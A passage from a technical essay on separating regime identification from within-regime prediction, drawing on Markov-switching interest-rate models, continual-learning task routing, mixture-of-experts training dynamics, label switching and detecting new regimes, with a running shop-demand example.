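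Ang and Bekaert also improved identification by using more data. In regime models, a common problem is that the probability of a regime can stay close to one half even in hindsight. Models that included other countries' rates, or the difference between long-term and short-term rates, distinguished the regimes better than models of one country's short-term rate alone. They also forecast better, but not all of that improvement can be credited to identification, because the extra series also help to predict the short-term rate within a regime. The difference between long and short rates, for example, partly reflects what investors expect short rates to do. The test period was also only 30 months, which may contain few changes of regime.

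### Classifying pictures without the task label

In class-incremental learning, the system only has to identify which task the picture in front of it belongs to, so the manager's second problem with the future doesn't arise. The comparison is also simple, because researchers test a classifier twice, once with the task given and once without.

Kim and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, alongside their theorems on how the loss divides. One test split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes each. HAT, a method that protects the parts of a network that matter for earlier tasks, classified 84.0% of the pictures correctly when it was told which task each came from, and 41.1% when it wasn't. It chose the class with the highest score in both cases, so it classified a picture correctly without the task label only if it also did so with the label. Withholding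 the label therefore made it misclassify 51% of the pictures that it could otherwise classify.

Training each task with CSI then raised accuracy to 92.0% with the task label and 63.3% without it. CSI is an out-of-distribution detector that learns to tell the task's pictures from altered copies, such as rotated ones. Both parts improved, since CSI replaced the whole training procedure for each task, but their contributions can be roughly separated. Without the task label, the system now lost 31% of the pictures it could classify with it. Accuracy without the label grew by a factor of 1.54, roughly the product of 1.10 from better classification within tasks and 1.41 from keeping more of those correct answers when the label was missing.

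The outputs for separately trained tasks can differ in scale, so Kim and colleagues also used a few saved examples to fit two numbers that rescale each task's outputs. This changes only identification, because the ranking of classes within a task stays the same. Rescaling raised accuracy without the task label from 63.3% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 45.7% to 51.7% on another image dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, split into five tasks.

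Kim and colleagues also applied ODIN, a simpler detector that slightly changes the input image and rescales the outputs, to networks that had finished training. The effects were small, but accuracy mostly rose and fell with the quality of detection. In SupSup, for example, the detection score rose from 79.2 to 80.6 and accuracy from 44.6% to 46.7%. One exception was LwF, whose detection got slightly worse while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ODIN's rescaling, which reduced LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks.

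### Why routing looked like a solved problem

By 2026, routers for large models seemed to have overcome this difficulty. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and have a separate adapter for each task. A system called SAME gave the correct adapter the most weight for 99.8% of inputs on an existing benchmark with six tasks, and for 96.1% on another with ten.

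These tests were easy because they had few tasks, so the router had few adapters to choose from, and because the wording of the questions revealed the task. If only one dataset has questions asking for the coordinates of a box, or a field labelled "Reference OCR token:", a router can recognise the dataset without using the image. DISCO, a system that routes from the text alone, matched more than 80% of inputs to the correct adapter on 17 of the 24 tasks in three earlier benchmarks.

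Yi and colleagues therefore built FLEX, a benchmark of 34 tasks. Each kind of question and answer appears in at least two datasets, and the questions follow shared templates. SAME's matching rate fell to 75.3% on FLEX. Routing became easy again when they added distinctive endings to the instructions, so the extra tasks alone did not make it hard.

They then replaced the routers in four systems and left the adapters unchanged. They tried four replacements, including a set of autoencoders like those in Expert Gate. In the table, "matching" is the share of inputs for which the correct adapter gets the most weight. The score is an average over the 34 tasks, each scored on its own scale of up to about 100.

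| System | Matching, original and best-scoring router | Score, original and best-scoring router | Score with oracle regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 64.0%, 80.2% | 50.3, 54.9 | 60.0 |
| SAME | 75.3%, 86.4% | 50.2, 54.2 | 58.2 |
| PureLoRA | 83.8%, 87.7% | 54.6, 56.1 | 60.0 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 79.7%, 86.3% | 44.4, 44.7 | 45.3 |

The largest improvement in matching, 16.3 percentage points in DISCO, also produced the largest gain in score, 4.6 points. The score rose less than the matching rate partly because the wrong adapter is often almost as good as the right one. Yi and colleagues tested six common mix-ups in PureLoRA, a simple system they built for comparison, by forcing it to use the wrong adapter. The score fell by 12.5 points on average compared with using the system's usual mixture of adapters. It fell by 45 points when the two tasks were different groups of classes from the same picture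 collection, but rose by 2 points when they were two similar sets of everyday questions about pictures.

DISCO raised the average score on picture classification from 44.9 to 59.5, but raised the score on multiple-choice questions only from 70.3 to 71.6. An adapter trained on other classes presumably tends to answer with the wrong class names, but it may still be able to choose between options A and B.

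Performance also depends on how much weight the right adapter gets. PureLoRA mixes all the adapters, weighting each one by how well its task fits the input. When Yi and colleagues made these weights more concentrated, the ranking of the adapters stayed the same, so matching did not change, but the score rose from 54.6 to 56.3. This was slightly above the best replacement router, although 56.3 was the best result from several settings. Using only the top adapter gave 54.3, which supports mixing adapters over choosing one, provided that the weights are concentrated enough.

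HiDe-LLaVA shows that a system's design can make identification almost irrelevant to performance. It uses the router only in its top layer and averages all the adapters in the other layers. On the six-task benchmark, Yi and colleagues forced it to use the first adapter for every input. The share of inputs matched to the correct adapter fell from 99.7% to 16.7%, but the score fell by only 0.2 points.

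DISCO also has a test of the other part, prediction within a regime. Its original design keeps retraining the component that passes image features to the language model, so adapters for early tasks later receive features they were not trained on. Freezing that component raised the score from 47.1 to 50.3. The router uses only text, processed by a separate frozen network, so this 3.3-point gain did not come from better identification. It is smaller than the 4.6 points from the best router and much smaller than the 9.7 points that the oracle regime would add to the repaired system. The oracle gain is not a strict maximum, because another task's adapter sometimes works better.

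### Better routing without better answers

ContLoRA, an image classifier from *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026), gives the opposite result. It keeps summary statistics for each class but no old pictures. A router compares an input's features with the statistics for each task and picks the three most likely tasks. The system applies the average of their adapters, and a final classifier then chooses among the classes of all tasks.

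Heidari and colleagues compared two routers while keeping the adapters and final classifier the same. In a separate comparison, they kept the adapters and router the same and replaced a final classifier trained on stored features with one calculated from summary statistics. They used CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects) and CUB-200 (birds), each split into ten.

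| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right adapter among the three chosen, weaker router | 93.5% | 65.7% | 92.4% |
| Right adapter among the three chosen, better router | 96.2% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| Change in accuracy from the better router (points) | −0.15 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Change in accuracy from the better final classifier (points) | +2.22 | +2.20 | +1.08 |

On ImageNet-R, the better router chose the right adapter for an additional 18% of inputs, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. On the other two datasets, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The better final classifier raised accuracy on all three.

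In the oracle test, however, giving the system the right adapter raised accuracy by 8.4 points on CIFAR-100, 12.8 on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on CUB-200. This seems to suggest that identification limits performance, but the oracle version also applies one adapter at full strength instead of three at a third each. Heidari and colleagues therefore warn that the gains don't measure the loss that better routing could recover.

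The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison. When the router picked only one adapter and applied it at full strength, accuracy was 88.4%, 71.1% and 88.1%, compared with 96.9%, 86.2% and 89.8% for the oracle. The remaining gaps of 8.5, 15.0 and 1.7 points come from choosing the wrong adapter. Selection therefore matters, at least when the system uses a single adapter. Finding the right adapter helps much less when it is then mixed with two wrong ones.

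Even this comparison probably overstates what a router could achieve. The oracle is given the picture's task, which in class-incremental learning is part of the answer. Using the right adapter may also make the picture's features resemble those of the classes in that task, which would give the final classifier some of this information. A real router has to infer the task from the picture, and the pictures that are hard to route are likely to be hard for the final classifier too.

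The better final classifier chooses among the classes of all tasks, so it also identifies the task, as the theorems of Kim and colleagues imply for any such classifier. Some of its 2.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from confusing classes from different tasks less often, rather than from better within-regime prediction. To separate the two effects, Heidari and colleagues would have to report how often each classifier chose a class from the right task.

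### Conditions that make each part the limit

Identification tends to limit performance when regimes look alike but need different answers. Expert Gate distinguished scenes, birds and flowers almost perfectly. But Kim and colleagues report that it reached only 43.2% accuracy on handwritten digits split into five pairs, while HAT reached 99.9% when given the pair. Classifying digits within a pair was easy, so nearly all of the difficulty lay in identifying the pair.

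The number of regimes also affects which part limits performance. When Kim and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of 10, HAT's accuracy with the task given hardly changed, from 84.0% to 85.0%, but its accuracy without the task fell from 41.1% to 25.6%. The classes were the same in both cases, but with fewer classes in each task, more of the problem was telling tasks apart rather than telling classes apart within a task.

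Within-regime prediction is more likely to be the limit when regimes are easy to identify or when confusing them does little harm. It can also be the limit when a regime is rare, because the predictor has few examples to learn from. Ang and Bekaert doubt that, without data from 1979 to 1982, anyone could reliably estimate the way American interest rates fall back from high levels. A forecaster who lacked those data could recognise a period of high rates immediately and still not know what would happen next. Both parts limited Kim and colleagues' system with CSI on Tiny-ImageNet, which was split into five tasks of 40 classes each. Its accuracy was 68.4% when it was given the task label and 22.7 points lower when it was not.

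If identification is the limit but the available data can't improve it, a system that doesn't depend on identification may be the better choice. On ImageNet-R, ContLoRA's better router ranked the right task first for only 69.7% of pictures. Heidari and colleagues also tested a simpler system that has no router and adds up all its adapters. Its accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 73.3% for ContLoRA, although it had the advantage of storing features from earlier tasks. On CIFAR-100, where the router was right 88.0% of the time, ContLoRA was 4 points more accurate than the simpler system.

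## How errors in one part damage the other

The bound that adds the loss from identification to the loss from prediction applies to a predictor that has finished learning. While it is still learning, errors in one part can cause errors in the other. The shop manager will misjudge ordinary demand if she files promotion days as ordinary ones. If her figure for promotions is wrong, she will recognise fewer of them and collect less data to correct it with. Parts that learn at different times can also become mismatched. In DISCO, later training changed the features that the early adapters received.

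### Data filed under the wrong regime

The damage from mislabeled data depends on how the mistakes arose. Suppose the manager has a long sales record in which 15.9% of the days in each regime have the wrong label. In one version, a careless clerk mislabeled days at random. In the other, the manager had no labels and counted every day with sales below 120 as ordinary. This mislabels the same share of days because 120 is one standard deviation from each regime's average.

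| | Truth | Random mistakes | Sorted at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100 | 106.3 | 96.7 |
| Promotion average | 140 | 133.7 | 143.3 |
| Standard deviation in each regime | 20 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Probability of a promotion after sales of 130 | 73% | 61% | 86% |

Random labeling errors make the regimes look more alike than they are, because 15.9% of the days labeled ordinary are typical promotion days. When the model assigns the labels itself, its errors make the regimes look more different than they are, because it mislabels only the busiest ordinary days and the quietest promotion days.

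The last row of the table shows how errors in the fitted demand curves make identification worse in turn. The calculation starts from even odds and uses the demand curves fitted to each file. The clerk's labels make the manager too unsure of the regime, and her own labels make her too confident.

Self-made labels can even create regimes that don't exist. If promotions had no effect and demand always averaged 100, splitting the days at 100 would still give two groups, averaging 84 and 116. *K*-means, a standard grouping algorithm, similarly assigns each observation entirely to one group. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013) gives a general argument that *k*-means consistently finds groups with less overlap than expectation-maximisation (EM) does.

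Neither more data nor repeating the procedure will correct this error. The midpoint between 96.7 and 143.3 is still 120, so the manager would sort the days as before. Even if she started from the true averages of 100 and 140, she would sort the days at 120 and end up with estimates of 96.7 and 143.3.

*The adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models* (Lember and Koloydenko, 2008) describes the same fault in a common way of fitting regime models like Hamilton's. Viterbi training finds the most probable sequence of regimes, re-estimates each regime's parameters as if that sequence were correct, and repeats. Even when it starts from the true parameters and has unlimited data, it generally moves away from them.

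Soft assignment avoids this. *Adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models* (2007) explains that, with a large enough sample, EM leaves the true parameters almost unchanged. But Viterbi training needs less computation and is more stable, so Lember and Koloydenko keep it and add a correction that stops it from moving away from the true parameters. They report an appreciable gain in precision in simulations. In the shop, such a correction would allow for the 3.3 units by which sorting moves each average outwards.

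Random mistakes need a different correction. They multiply the gap between the averages by 1 − 2 × 0.159, or 0.68. If the manager knows the clerk's error rate, she can divide the measured gap of 27.3 by 0.68 to recover the true gap of 40.

She can also wait for more days before filing one under a regime. Suppose she knows that three consecutive days belong to the same regime, and sorts them together by their average. The share of misfiled days falls from 15.9% to 4.2%, and she learns averages of 99.6 and 140.4. However, she can then update her predictors only every three days, and if the regime switches partway through a group, that group contains days from both regimes.

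### Predictors that lose their data

When a system identifies regimes by which predictor fits best, a bad predictor can fail to receive the data that would correct it. Suppose the manager mistypes her promotion average as 300 and files each day under whichever average is closer. A day then counts as a promotion only if sales exceed 200, which happens on about 1 in 740 promotion days. A record of 100 days will probably contain no such day, so the 300 estimate never changes. The ordinary predictor gets all the data and learns an average of 120, which is the pooled forecast, and the promotion predictor is never used.

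EM would not get stuck in this particular way if she kept the two regimes equally probable. It gives the bad predictor a tiny weight on every day, but then divides by the total of those weights. The busiest days account for most of that total, so the first update would lower the predictor's estimate to roughly the highest sales on record.

Plain gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps, has no such division. It changes each expert in proportion to the probability that the gate gives it. An expert with a probability of 1% therefore learns from the same error a hundred times more slowly than one with a probability of 100%. Experts that are slightly better early on get more data, improve faster and then get even more data. This can leave other experts almost unused, a failure known as routing collapse.

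The gate is also slow to rediscover an expert it has neglected. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse the usual kind of gate, which gives each expert a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When an expert's probability p is small, its score gets only a weak training signal, and a change in the score hardly changes the probability. With two experts, the two effects together give

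rate of change of p = 2 × p² × (1 − p)² × advantage

where the advantage measures how much the loss would fall if weight moved to the neglected expert. If the advantage stays at 1, p takes 6.6 units of time to rise from 10% to 50%. From 1% it takes 54 units, and from 0.1% it takes 506.

With more than two experts, a neglected expert can recover much faster. If the gate tends to give more weight to the worse of the other experts, the recovery time can grow only logarithmically in 1/p, because the training signal that moves weight away from these worse experts also helps the neglected one.

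Xu and colleagues also prove that starvation need not be permanent. In a simplified model where all experts learn the same target, every expert ends with a nonzero probability, because the error shrinks and the gate stops changing. But if the experts learn slowly, the gate can first concentrate on a few of them, as it would if none were learning. A neglected expert's final probability may also be very small, so the proof offers little assurance for a training run of limited length.

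They then trained small transformers with eight experts per layer on news text. When they removed the part of the gate's training signal that compared a neglected expert with a competitor on one class of text, the neglected expert took longer to recover. This supports the idea that a neglected expert needs a clear advantage on particular inputs to recover.

### Poor divisions of the data

The predictors can divide the data badly even when all of them are in use. Suppose the shop also holds clearance sales, with average demand of 400, and the manager fits three curves, each with a standard deviation of 20. If two curves start near 400 and one near 120, the first two will share the clearance days and the third will cover both ordinary and promotion days. Moving one of the first two down to the other regimes would divide the data better, but almost no days have sales around 250, so EM can't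 get there through small changes.

This problem is common. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) cites a 2016 proof by Jin and colleagues that, for mixtures of three or more normal distributions, EM with a random start can have a high probability of converging to a poor solution, even with unlimited data.

Candocia and colleagues study a model in which each expert fits a linear relation and a gate identifies clusters of inputs. The gate determines which data each expert trains on, and the experts' errors in turn change the gate. The researchers prove that a gradient version of EM finds a good solution if there are enough spare experts and the clusters are far enough apart. For m equally common clusters, the number of experts has to grow in proportion to m × ln m.

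The spare experts make it likely that at least one expert starts in each cluster. If six equally common clusters each need an expert, and every expert starts at a randomly chosen data point, six experts will cover all six clusters only 1.5% of the time. Sixteen experts will cover them 70% of the time, and 24 will cover them 93% of the time.

The experiments support the theory. Candocia and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50 and the number of experts from 2 to 100. Success rose sharply along the m × ln m curve and was rare for large m when the two numbers were equal. But starting with an expert in every cluster isn't strictly necessary. With sixteen experts and six equally common clusters, every run succeeded as long as nothing pushed the gate to use all its experts equally. This suggests some experts moved to clusters where none had started.

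The proof also requires a warm start, which means beginning from rough estimates instead of random values. In the experiments, experts with random starting values did almost as well once there were enough of them. With only eight experts, widely separated clusters were harder to learn than close ones, because each expert first fit the data near its starting point and could not cross the gap to a cluster that had no expert. Regimes can therefore be harder to discover even when they are easy to tell apart. A warm start is more likely to help if it puts experts in different regimes than if it only improves their first predictions.

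Large models often use a balancing term, a penalty that grows when the gate uses some experts more than others. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports that all experts in two image classifiers stayed in use with such a penalty, and attributes the absence of collapse to it. Most experts still specialised in one or two classes, so equal use overall doesn't prevent specialisation.

Candocia and colleagues compared training sixteen experts with and without a balancing penalty. A mild penalty did not change the success rate. Stronger penalties lowered it from 100% to between 25% and 45% when the clusters were equally common, and from 85% to the same range when they were not. Without the penalty, the gate concentrated on about as many experts as there were clusters, and the rest could be removed after training without loss of accuracy. With a strong penalty, nearly all sixteen were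 needed.

Forced balance can do harm. If the shop runs promotions on 10% of days but the penalty makes each predictor receive half the data, the promotion predictor will stay in use, but four fifths of its days will be ordinary ones. If those ordinary days are a random selection, it will learn an average of 108 instead of 140.

These experiments used simple artificial data, and people who build large models have other reasons to balance the experts, such as spreading the work evenly across computers. But the experiments show that a high rate of use is not evidence that the regimes have good predictors.

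### Swapped labels

Swapping the labels "1" and "2" in a regime model can leave its fit unchanged, so the program may swap them when the manager refits her model each month. If she applies the new probabilities to her old demand curves after a swap, she treats an 84% chance of a promotion as an 84% chance of an ordinary day, even though the probabilities and the curves are each correct. Her forecast falls from 134 units to 106, and her expected squared error rises from 615 to 1,355, far above the pooled predictor's 800.

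The simplest remedy is to order the regimes by a feature such as average demand, but this fails if the order itself can change. Boukardagha (2026), in *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing*, instead keeps a template for each regime and matches each newly estimated regime to the closest template. For normal distributions of a single quantity, the squared distance is

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

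Suppose the manager's ordinary template has an average of 100 and the promotion template has an average of 140, both with a standard deviation of 20. A new regime with an average of 137 and a standard deviation of 22 has a squared distance of 13 from the promotion template and 1,373 from the ordinary one, so it is clearly the promotion regime. If the model finds an extra regime, two regimes can share a template, and the template's probability is the sum of theirs.

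The templates change slowly. If each update moves a template a tenth of the way to the new estimate, the promotion average goes from 140 to 139.7. One bad estimate then does little damage, but after a real change the template takes about seven updates to move halfway to the new value.

Boukardagha used this method to divide money among shares, bonds, gold, oil and the dollar. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 2.18, compared with 1.59 for equal holdings and 1.18 for American shares alone. A method that looked for similar past days, without using regimes, traded much more and had larger losses. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of stable labels, because the alternatives had no regime labels to swap.

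### Examples from before a switch

A network that infers the regime from its input can suffer from contamination without any change to its weights. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested this with small transformers that predict an output from examples in the input sequence. The output is a weighted sum of an example's two input numbers in the linear regime, and of their squares in the quadratic regime. Each sequence uses new coefficients for the sum.

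Rød and colleagues trained transformers in three ways:

- Sequential training used only linear sequences in the first half and only quadratic ones in the second.
- Mixed training used linear sequences in the first half and both kinds in the second.
- Random training used both kinds throughout.

No training sequence contained a switch. In the main test, the transformers saw up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and had to answer a quadratic question. Rød and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each combination and also tested switches from quadratic to linear.

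Without linear examples, the error was almost always close to zero after more than two quadratic ones, as expected, since two examples are enough to work out two weights. The more linear examples came first, the higher the error. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but each helped less than the one before. The paper plots these errors as curves and gives no single number for the effect, whose size varied greatly with how the transformer was trained. After many linear examples, the randomly trained transformer improved only slightly with more quadratic ones, while the sequentially trained one recovered fastest.

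The sequential transformer's advantage came with much larger errors when the switch went from quadratic to linear. Rød and colleagues attribute these errors to catastrophic forgetting. The model may have been less affected by the linear examples partly because it had become worse at using them.

These results don't show that transformers can't handle a switch. Using every example is reasonable for a predictor trained only on sequences from one regime, as it is for a Bayesian mixture that assumes a fixed regime. The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on sequences with switches came close to the best possible predictions, so a network needs switches in its training data if it will have to handle them later.

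Rød and colleagues also cite an experiment by Coleman and colleagues with Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023. The model answered every question about a set of short stories correctly when each story had its own prompt. With eight stories in one prompt, its accuracy fell to about 75%. Summarising the earlier stories didn't help, but removing the oldest ones stabilised performance. The manager's short window of recent sales works in the same way, by dropping the oldest data.

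### When the damage is small

Errors about how regimes switch can do surprisingly little harm. In *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities*, Modée, Li and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data in which the chance of a switch depended on the last observation, an outside variable, or how the last observation affected the model's fit. They then fitted models with the right and wrong switching rules, including one with constant probabilities, and compared their one-step-ahead forecasts.

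The errors differed by less than 1% in nearly every comparison. In the main exception, which had three regimes and 500 observations, the correct model did worst. Its squared error was 1.6% higher than the best wrong model's, probably because it had many switching coefficients to estimate from little data. Some of its estimates were more than 100 times the true values.

Modée and colleagues explain that the forecast depends mostly on the regimes' averages, which all the models estimated well. The test was also mild. In one of the two-regime cases, moving the last observation from one regime's average to the other's changed the chance of staying in the first regime only from 77% to 82%, so a model that treats this chance as a constant 80% is only slightly wrong. Larger errors about switching could do more damage, such as the manager's belief that switches are fifty times rarer than they are.

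A forecast of the average can also hide errors about the regime. Modée and colleagues conclude that the inferred regimes depend on the switching rule, although their simulations measured how accurate the regime probabilities were only for correct models. The better evidence comes from their study of monthly changes in US government bond yields from 1961 to 2024, with three regimes that differ mainly in volatility.

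Letting the switching probabilities depend on the level of interest rates improved the fit for all four maturities studied. For one-month bonds, the gain was 21 nats over 662 months, or about 0.03 nats a month. A measure with a heavier penalty for extra parameters favoured the change only for the two shortest maturities. The estimated regimes changed more noticeably than the fit. For one-month bonds, the estimated variance in the calmest regime was four times as high as with constant switching probabilities. The switching rule could therefore matter to an investor who needs to know the risk in each regime, even if it barely affects the average forecast.

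Pouzo, Psaradakis and Sola (2025), in *On the Robustness of Mixture Models*, prove that a model can sometimes learn the right predictors even when its switching rule is badly wrong. In their setting, regimes persist and the chance of a switch can depend on other variables, but the fitted model treats each period's regime as an independent draw. As the data grow, its estimates of each regime's average, standard deviation and response to outside inputs still approach the true values.

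If the shop manager shuffled the days in her sales record, she would lose all information about how long promotions last. EM could still recover both sales curves from the distribution of sales alone, because half the days would come from a curve centred on 100 and half from one centred on 140. But she would need the original order to estimate the switching rate and run Hamilton's filter, so she couldn't use the shuffled record to tell whether tomorrow will be a promotion day.

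The proof requires the regimes' long-run frequencies to stay the same, and any outside inputs to be unrelated to both the regime and the random noise in the outcome. In simulations where the true average of one regime was 1, the estimate was 0.09 too high with 200 observations but almost exactly right with 3,200. When an input was correlated with the noise, the estimate was still 0.24 too low with 3,200 observations. Such an input can bias a model even without regimes, so this error has a separate cause.

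The result also fails if yesterday's outcome directly affects today's, for example because customers who stocked up yesterday stay away today. The order of the days then contains information about the predictors as well as the switches. In simulations of this kind, Pouzo and colleagues found that the estimate of one regime's constant term was still 0.46 below its true value of 1 after 3,200 observations.

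## What happens when the regime is new

A predictor that only compares known regimes will always rate one of them as most probable, even when they all fit badly. For example, when the shop sold 200 units after the fire at its only competitor, the two-regime filter put the probability of a promotion close to 1.

If demand now averages 200, more data won't correct the mistake, because the filter treats every busy day as further evidence of a promotion. Its forecast never rises above 138 units, so it is 62 units too low on average, which adds 3,844 to the squared error every day.

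### Testing whether any regime fits

The manager therefore needs to rank the known regimes and also test whether the best one fits well. The out-of-distribution detectors that Kim and colleagues linked to task identification can provide this test when the regime can be identified from the inputs. If it can be identified only from sales, she can check how far sales are from their average under the best-fitting regime.

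Suppose she suspects a new regime whenever sales exceed 200, three standard deviations above the promotion average. This gives a false alarm on about 1 promotion day in 740. Sales would exceed the threshold on half the days of a new regime that averages 200, but on only 7% of days if the new regime averages 170. Lowering the threshold to 180 raises that 7% to 31%, but it also raises false alarms to about 1 promotion day in 44.

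Testing several days together works better. The average of five promotion days exceeds 167 units about once in 740 times, but in a regime averaging 170 it does so nearly two thirds of the time. This test adds a delay of up to five days.

### Reserving probability for a new regime

A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. In soft weighting, the natural alternative is to reserve some probability for a regime that hasn't occurred yet. A common way to do this is the Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from an imaginary restaurant where each new customer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, and occasionally starts a new table. If n_k of the n days so far belonged to regime k, the probabilities for the next day are

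P(regime k) = n_k / (n + α) and P(new regime) = α / (n + α)

where α sets how readily new regimes appear.

Suppose the manager has records of 50 ordinary days and 50 promotion days, and sets α to 1. Before she sees the day's sales, the probability of a new regime is 1/101, or about 1%. She also has to specify what a new regime might look like, so suppose she expects its average daily sales to come from a bell curve with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60. Sales of 200 are then about 13 times as likely in a new regime as in a promotion, and seeing them raises the probability of a new regime to 20%. If she sells 200 again the next day, and both days belong to the same regime, the probability rises to 94%.

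The answer depends on her guess about what new regimes look like. If she had used a standard deviation of 30 instead of 60, the first day would have raised the probability to only 8%. The basic formula also treats each day as a separate draw, but the shop's regimes last for weeks, so she should give extra weight to staying in yesterday's regime.

### Too many regimes or too few

With α equal to 1, the formula gives an expected total of about 5 regimes in the first 100 days and between 7 and 8 in the first 1,000. The shop had only two before the fire, so this prior could lead the manager to split a regime that she should keep whole. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA3 similarly stored too many rules.

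Splitting one regime into several wastes data. If the manager divides 20 promotion days among five supposed regimes, she has four days for each. The expected squared error of each estimated average is then 100, compared with 20 if she pools all the days. She also has to work out which of five nearly identical regimes is active. Adams and MacKay's changepoint method is the extreme case, because it treats every regime as new.

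Using too few regimes mixes data that should be kept separate. Suppose she groups ten days from the new regime, averaging 200, with 40 promotion days averaging 140. Her promotion average becomes 152. Predicting with that average adds 144 to the squared error on later promotion days and 2,304 on days in the new regime.

Merging is sometimes the smaller mistake. If the ten new days came from a regime averaging 145, the merged average would be 141. That is 4 units too low for the new regime, but it uses 50 days of data, so its expected squared error there is about 24, compared with 40 for an estimate from the ten new days alone. Partial pooling is a compromise that keeps the new regime separate but also uses data from the others while the new one has few data.

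### Falling back on a general model

A manager who recognises that a regime is new still doesn't know what to forecast. Until she has data from the regime, her safest choice may be a general model trained on data from many conditions. Some recent adapter systems have such a fallback because they leave the original model unchanged.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *iGSP*, added adapters to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. For each task, their system stores the average features of some of its pictures and of its class names. It compares each new input with these averages and uses the closest task's adapters if the distance is below a fixed threshold. Otherwise it uses the original CLIP.

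In the test, the system learned 11 image collections one after another, including aircraft, food, handwritten digits and satellite images. Its average accuracy on tasks it had not learned yet was 69.9%, compared with 69.4% for CLIP without any training on these tasks. S-Prompts, an older method that uses the prompts of the most similar known task, reached 52.2%. This lower accuracy is consistent with S-Prompts confidently mistaking new tasks for known ones, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

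The fallback therefore prevented harm but brought almost no improvement on new tasks. On tasks it had learned, the system reached a final accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 65.3% for CLIP. The tasks were fairly easy to tell apart because their subjects differ so much and the system can use the class names. Cui and colleagues set the threshold by hand and concede that this may make it less reliable under other kinds of shift.

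*Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (Taetz, Bleser-Taetz and da Silva, 2026) gives each task its own threshold for reconstruction error. Its system describes human movements in words and generates movements from descriptions. Like Expert Gate, the system chooses the task whose autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error, but it also checks whether that error is normal for the task. Each task's threshold is two standard deviations above its average error in training. If an input exceeds the threshold for every task, the system uses a general adapter.

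This rule wrongly sent between 0% and 9.9% of inputs from known tasks to the general adapter. If reconstruction errors followed a bell curve, a cut-off of two standard deviations would reject 2.3%. The higher rates may arise because the thresholds were set using the autoencoders' own training data, which the autoencoders probably reconstruct better than new examples. Taetz and colleagues report no matching figure for how often the system recognised a new task, so the rule's benefit is less clear than its error rate on known tasks.

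The rule may also become less sensitive as a system learns more tasks, because an unfamiliar input needs to pass only one of the tests. If each test wrongly accepted 5% of unfamiliar inputs, independently of the others, 23% of those inputs would pass at least one test with five known tasks, and 64% would with 20. The reported figures are compatible with this. When the system described movements, the share of the first task's inputs sent to the general adapter fell from 5.9% to zero as it learned later tasks, presumably because some of those inputs passed another task's test.

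### Combining what the system already knows

A new regime may resemble several old ones, in which case combining their predictors could work better than using a general model. In Shan and colleagues' experiment, a network solved an unfamiliar task by combining skills from three earlier ones. This works only if the known parts can produce the right answer. For example, if the old predictors give 100 and 140, no weighted average of them can reach 200.

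Taetz and colleagues measured how accurately their systems predicted the next piece of text or movement in each task just before learning that task. They compared using only the best-fitting adapter with blending the outputs of the best two, testing text and movement separately under two ways of training the adapters. Blending raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by 8 points in the other.

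These figures come from a test that always gives the system the correct beginning of the answer. When the blended systems had to write whole descriptions for tasks they had already learned, the results were almost useless. With one set of adapters, a score for overlap with human descriptions fell from 11.3 to 0.04. Part of the drop may be because the blended system also used a simpler method to choose its words. The drop may also have come from the two adapters predicting different continuations, and from early errors causing more errors later in the sentence.

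### Adapting as data arrive

If outcomes arrive soon after the forecasts, the manager can learn the new regime's average directly. But many systems receive only inputs for long periods. A traffic camera, for example, receives no correct labels for the vehicles it photographs. Test-time adaptation updates a predictor from these unlabelled inputs while it is in use, for instance by adjusting it to their average or training it on its own most confident answers.

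Suppose a camera distinguishes cars from lorries by their apparent length. Cars average 4.5 metres and lorries 8.5, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the two are equally common. With a cut-off at 6.5 metres, the camera misclassifies 2.3% of vehicles. A new lens then makes everything look 1.5 metres longer. Many cars now appear longer than the cut-off, and the error rate rises to 15.4%. If the camera resets its cut-off each day to the average apparent length of the vehicles it sees, the cut-off becomes 8 metres and the error rate returns to 2.3%.

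But suppose lorries are banned from the road on Sundays. The average vehicle is then a car, so the adapting camera classifies half of all cars as lorries. The next table gives the error rates over a full week, assuming equal traffic every day.

| | Fixed cut-off | Adapting cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Old lens | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| New lens | 17.6% | 9.1% |

Adaptation halves the error rate under the new lens but quadruples it under the old one. This is again an identification problem, because the average length alone doesn't show whether the lens or the traffic has changed, so the camera makes the same correction in both cases.

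A system that trains on its own answers can also reinforce its errors over a long stream, as the manager did with her self-made labels. One safeguard is to periodically reset the system to a saved copy of the original model. Each reset also erases anything useful the system has learned since, so frequent resets suit short-lived changes better than lasting ones.

### Unfamiliar tasks in the prompt

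Whether a network can handle a new regime through in-context learning depends on how varied its training was. Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers must train on enough different tasks before they can learn unseen linear relations from examples. Those unseen relations came from the same distribution as the training ones. Wurgaft and colleagues later found the same effect.

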